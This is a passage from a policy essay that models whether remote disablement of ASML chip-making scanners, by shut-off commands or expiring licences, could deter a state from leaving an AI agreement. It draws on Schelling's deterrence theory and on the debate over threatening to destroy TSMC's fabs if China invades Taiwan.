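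Two weak threats can also add up to a sufficient one. Say a shut-off command has a 30 percent chance of working and would remove 80 percent of the value, while service withdrawal is 90 percent likely but would remove only 20 percent. Separately, they give a pL of 0.24 and 0.18, and neither deters. If service withdrawal matters only where the shut-off has failed, the two together remove an expected share of:

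0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.37

That is enough to deter a state from leaving if the two chances are independent. They might not be, since a government too nervous to order a shut-off might also hesitate to withdraw service.

### Why a state might doubt the threat

The chance p is the chance that the other parties order disablement multiplied by the chance that it then works. If a switch works 80 percent of the time and there is a 50 percent chance that the other parties use it, p is only 0.4.

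The state can lower the second probability by choosing when to leave and disconnecting its scanners first. McKinney and Harris describe a similar race over Taiwan. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond. A fab could disconnect its scanners much faster than that, and the other governments might need days just to agree that the state had left.

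They might then decide against disablement. Chinese fabs make ordinary chips for foreign cars and appliances, and China would probably retaliate, as it did over Nexperia. ASML would lobby against the order because disabling the tools would show every other customer that a government can stop their fabs too. Peter Harris made a similar point about Taiwan in *How Taiwan Can Help to Deter a Chinese Invasion* (19FortyFive, 2023), writing that America's allies could cut captured chip factories off from their suppliers but wouldn't necessarily do so. The world was still buying Russian oil and gas fifteen months into the war in Ukraine.

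Disablement has an advantage over nuclear retaliation as a threat because the other parties would have a practical reason to carry it out. Zagare (2023) criticizes classical deterrence theory for assuming that leaders are rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring others. Retaliating wouldn't undo a nuclear attack, so an enemy might not expect a rational government to do it. Disabling scanners after a breakout would still prevent the state from making chips. This reason weakens as the fabs finish more chips, and if the state already had most of the chips it wanted, disablement would serve little purpose beyond revenge.

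The threat is also less believable when it is out of proportion to the offence. Schelling observes that tanks sent to control a riot may lack credibility because they threaten too much, and that a mildly electrified bumper protects them better. Few governments would believe that ASML would stop every fab in China over one cancelled inspection, but they might believe that it would withhold one fab's licence key for a week. An agreement whose only threat was to stop every fab would invite a state to break the rules in small steps.

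The history of economic sanctions is little help in estimating p. A threat of sanctions that works never has to be carried out, so the sanctions that governments do impose are mostly cases where the threat failed. Western governments threatened Russia with severe sanctions if it invaded Ukraine, and it still invaded in February 2022. This case shows that such threats can fail, but not how often they do.

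An uncertain threat can still deter. Schelling, in *The strategy of conflict*, questioned the usual assumption that a trip wire either works or doesn't, and that the enemy is sure which. A 30 percent chance of losing almost everything may be enough to deter a state that would gain only slightly by leaving.

### Making it harder to back down

Schelling's solution is for the threatening side to give up some of its own choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an attacker has to assume it will fight. Schelling writes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself.

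An expiring licence deters a state from leaving better than a shut-off command does. Schelling borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which blames an accident on whoever had the last opportunity to avoid it. He argues that in a confrontation both sides want to avoid, the side that leaves this opportunity to the other often has the advantage. A shut-off command requires the other parties to take the final step, and the state can hope that they won't. If the licence expires on its own, they only have to wait, and the state can keep its scanners working by letting the inspectors back in.

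But someone can still renew the licence. In Schelling's view, deterrence usually fails because the adversary thinks it sees an option that the threatening government forgot to close off. A state leaving an agreement would look for that option with the government most dependent on its chips, and might offer to resume exports in return for another month of licence keys.

Dividing control among several governments makes such a bargain harder, but the effect depends on what they have to agree to. Suppose control is shared by five states, not including the one leaving, and each decides independently. After a breakout, each has a 60 percent chance of favouring disablement. While the state complies, each has a 90 percent chance of approving a renewal, since delays or unrelated disputes sometimes prevent approval.

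| | Three of five must agree | Four of five must agree |
|---|---|---|
| They send a shut-off command after a breakout | 68% | 34% |
| They let a licence lapse after a breakout | 68% | 91% |
| They fail to renew a complying state's licence, at each renewal | 0.9% | 8% |

Requiring a fourth vote makes a shut-off command much less likely and a lapse much more likely, since a lapse occurs when the states can't agree. With monthly renewals, a complying state's chance of at least one mistaken lapse in a year would rise from 10 percent under the three-vote rule to 64 percent under the four-vote rule, and few governments would join on those terms.

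Mistaken lapses also weaken deterrence. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, writes that the target has to see the harm as contingent on its own behaviour, so it needs some assurance that it will be left alone if it complies. Suppose a complying state sees a 10 percent chance that a fault or a false accusation will stop its scanners, and expects to lose half of its gains from the agreement if that happens. S then falls from 60 to 57, and the pL needed for deterrence rises from 0.30 to 0.33.

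The other parties could also announce in advance exactly when they would disable scanners. Backing down would then embarrass them, which makes the threat more believable. But they would also be reminding the target's people, and other customers, that a foreign government can stop their factories. A debate about Taiwan shows how serious this drawback can be.

### The debate over destroying TSMC

McKinney and Harris published "Broken Nest" in the US Army War College's journal in November 2021. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought for it, so they looked for ways to make Taiwan not worth conquering. Their most controversial idea was that Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. Their precedent was Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck the iron ore mines that Germany wanted. To persuade Beijing that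 Taiwan would sacrifice its most valuable industry, they suggested a mechanism that would operate automatically once an invasion was confirmed, but they didn't say who would confirm it.

Eric Chan, of the US Air Force, replied in the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC* that losing chips would be just one more harm for Xi Jinping among much greater ones. Cliff (2022), in *Broken Nest*, a War College podcast about the article, partly agreed. China exports more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan, nearly 5 percent of its economy, and would probably lose that trade in a war whatever happened to TSMC. Harris answered that a leader who accepts great losses for Taiwan won't necessarily accept unlimited ones. That is true, but it doesn't show that losing TSMC would change the leader's mind. McKinney and Harris conceded in their own reply in Taiwan News that none of their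 proposed punishments would be enough alone.

Other critics thought the threat was unnecessary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argued that the United States could make captured fabs useless without force, by barring American companies from supporting them. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, objected that this reasoning was almost an invitation to seize TSMC. He expected Chinese engineers to eventually find a good enough way to run the machines, as he thought they had with DUV scanners. He is probably right that a slow decline deters less than a certain and permanent loss. But his DUV example is weaker than it looks, because ASML was still servicing China's scanners.

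There was also a dispute about whether Taiwan's willingness to hurt itself would deter China. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* pointed out that a signal isn't effective just because it hurts the sender, and preferred an embargo on chip sales to China. Likewise, ASML's losses from disabling scanners would show that the other parties were serious, but only the harm to the state's chip production counts towards L.

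Publicity about the threat to destroy TSMC caused problems for Taiwan. Robbins (2023), in *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips*, reports that the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab had found 2,900 items of suspicious information from Chinese actors or accounts since December 2021. Many of them claimed that the United States would blow up TSMC. McKinney and Harris had proposed that Taiwan make the threat to deter Beijing, and carry it out only after an invasion, but the messages usually left that out. In May 2023, after an American congressman mentioned the idea, Taiwan's defence minister reassured the public by denying that it could happen.

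Some Americans wanted Washington to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded Taiwan. Elbridge Colby, later nominated to a senior Pentagon post, argued that the decision shouldn't be left to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan*.

After Bloomberg reported on ASML's remote shut-off in May 2024, McKinney welcomed it as a "soft kill" that could disable all the machines almost simultaneously. He thought the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government made the threat more credible. This seems plausible for Taiwan, since the Dutch wouldn't be sacrificing their own factories. But McKinney also wrote that the Dutch government had practised using the switch, whereas Bloomberg reported only that the government had simulated an invasion.

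McKinney warned that China could cut the fifteen fibre-optic cables connecting Taiwan to the internet before invading, and so block the command to disable the tools. Chinese vessels had already severed the two that serve the island of Matsu. He recommended a hard-to-jam satellite network so that the command could still get through.

### Leaving a treaty and invading an island

A satellite network would do nothing for an AI agreement, because the scanners' owner would be the one cutting the connection.

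Several of the arguments about Taiwan change when the threat concerns an AI agreement. Chan's main objection largely disappears, because chips would no longer be a minor consideration. A state that invades Taiwan does so mainly for other reasons, but a state that leaves an agreement and turns its fabs to AI chips does so to get the chips, which disablement would deny it.

Cliff's deeper criticism is that McKinney and Harris treat China as a single rational actor that weighs material losses and gains. He argues that governments often act against their countries' interests, and that Taiwan's value to Beijing is almost entirely symbolic, so outsiders can't calculate how much Beijing would give up for it. The formula above relies on the same simplification, which is somewhat more reasonable for a breakout because planners can at least try to estimate the value of AI chips' material uses. But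 leaders who had staked their authority on winning an AI race, or who feared that a rival was about to win it, might leave the agreement despite almost any material loss.

The other parties would also be less likely to carry out the threat after a withdrawal from a treaty than after an invasion. An invasion would already have stopped much of the trade between China and the West, so disabling some scanners would add little to the damage. After a withdrawal, trade might be going on as usual, and the other parties would be the ones who disrupted it. An invasion is also unmistakable, whereas a state could leave an agreement gradually while denying it.

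Disablement is a milder option than the one in "Broken Nest". Taiwan couldn't rebuild a demolished fab if the invaders changed their minds, but ASML could switch a scanner back on. This makes disablement easier to order and gives a state that has left the agreement a reason to return, but it also lets that state hope to negotiate an early end to the shut-off. McKinney argues that a deterrent is stronger when the bad outcome is locked in, so a reversible shut-off is more credible but somewhat less severe. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, likewise treats a deterrent's effect as depending on both credibility and severity.

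Chan thought that restricting chips could deter provocations short of invasion, such as harassment at sea. He wanted Taiwan to do it deniably, for example by delaying expansion of a TSMC plant in China without admitting why. Small penalties would also suit an AI agreement, but they would need to be acknowledged. If a scanner stopped and ASML blamed a software fault, the state might not realise that it was being penalised for turning inspectors away.

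McKinney's warning about export controls does apply to an AI agreement. Tighter controls in peacetime leave a country with less to lose, which weakens a later threat to cut off everything. He adds that if China's efforts to replace foreign technology fail, seizing Taiwan's fabs may look like its only way to catch up. Strict limits on chips under an AI agreement could similarly raise V, because a state that broke out would be the only one with a large new supply.

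### What a delay is worth

Much of the evidence about broken locks and ageing scanners suggests that disablement would delay a breakout rather than prevent it. A delay can still deter a state from leaving, because many of a breakout's advantages depend on getting the chips before others can react.

Suppose a breakout is worth 100 to the state if it gets its chips while the other parties are unprepared, but only 40 if those parties have had a year to respond. In that year they could impose sanctions, expand their own chip production or prepare to attack the state's data centres. A lock that holds for a year would therefore remove 60 percent of the breakout's value, even if the state eventually makes every chip it planned. With L at 0.6, p needs to be only 0.5 for pL to reach the 0.3 required in the original example.

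But the delay has to be long enough for the other parties to respond. If the state needs six months to make its chips and the others need twelve to respond, a two-month delay changes very little, while a seven-month delay lets them respond before the chips are made. Two months might be enough if the others had already agreed on sanctions and kept spare production capacity. Preparing the response in advance could therefore make the same lock a stronger deterrent.

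A delay also leaves the other parties free to take stronger action later. Sisson (2022) makes this argument for threatening China with punishment over Taiwan, which doesn't start a war immediately but keeps that option open if the threat fails. Similarly, if the state's engineers restarted the disabled scanners after four months, the other parties would have lost some trade and leverage but could still escalate.

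The other parties shouldn't assume that the state expects the same delay as they do. If its engineers had secretly found a way to bypass the lock in a week, the state would estimate L to be near zero and leave, while the other parties still expected a year's delay.

### Secret and public switches

A secret switch can't deter Beijing from leaving. If Beijing doesn't know that the switch exists, it sets p at zero. In the original example, leaving is then worth 90 and staying 60, so Beijing leaves however well the switch works. The switch could still defeat the breakout, since an owner who suspects nothing is less likely to disconnect the scanners.

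Revealing the switch makes deterrence possible but also gives the state time to prepare. Suppose a secret switch has an 80 percent chance of working and would remove half the value of a breakout. If the state learns about the switch and takes precautions, the chance falls to 40 percent. The expected loss, pL, is then 0.2, which is too little to deter the state and half what the secret switch would inflict if the state broke out. In that case, governments would do better to keep the switch secret. Publishing makes sense if the switch would still be strong enough to deter afterwards, for instance if it removed 80 percent of the value, making pL 0.32.

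This is another reason to prefer an expiring licence to a hidden command. Engineers can design a licence lock to stay secure even when an opponent knows everything about it except the vendor's private key, whereas a shut-off command depends much more on surprise. The state's own inspectors could watch a test scanner stop when its licence lapsed, which would be far more convincing than a newspaper report.

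ASML's reported switch is somewhere between secret and public, because the company has never confirmed it. McKinney thought Taiwan and ASML were trying to send Beijing a message, and noted that Taiwan's new technology minister had implied that the island's EUV machines could be shut off over the internet. But the message is vague, and Beijing can't check it without examining one of those machines.

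No one has publicly claimed, even vaguely, that the immersion scanners in China can be disabled remotely. Chinese planners may still suspect that ASML could disable them, and that suspicion might deter them slightly even if it is wrong. A government could try to encourage that suspicion by bluffing. But China has hundreds of these scanners and could take the computers out of a few to look for a switch. If its engineers found nothing, Beijing might start to doubt the other parties' other threats, including the threat to withdraw service, which they could carry out.
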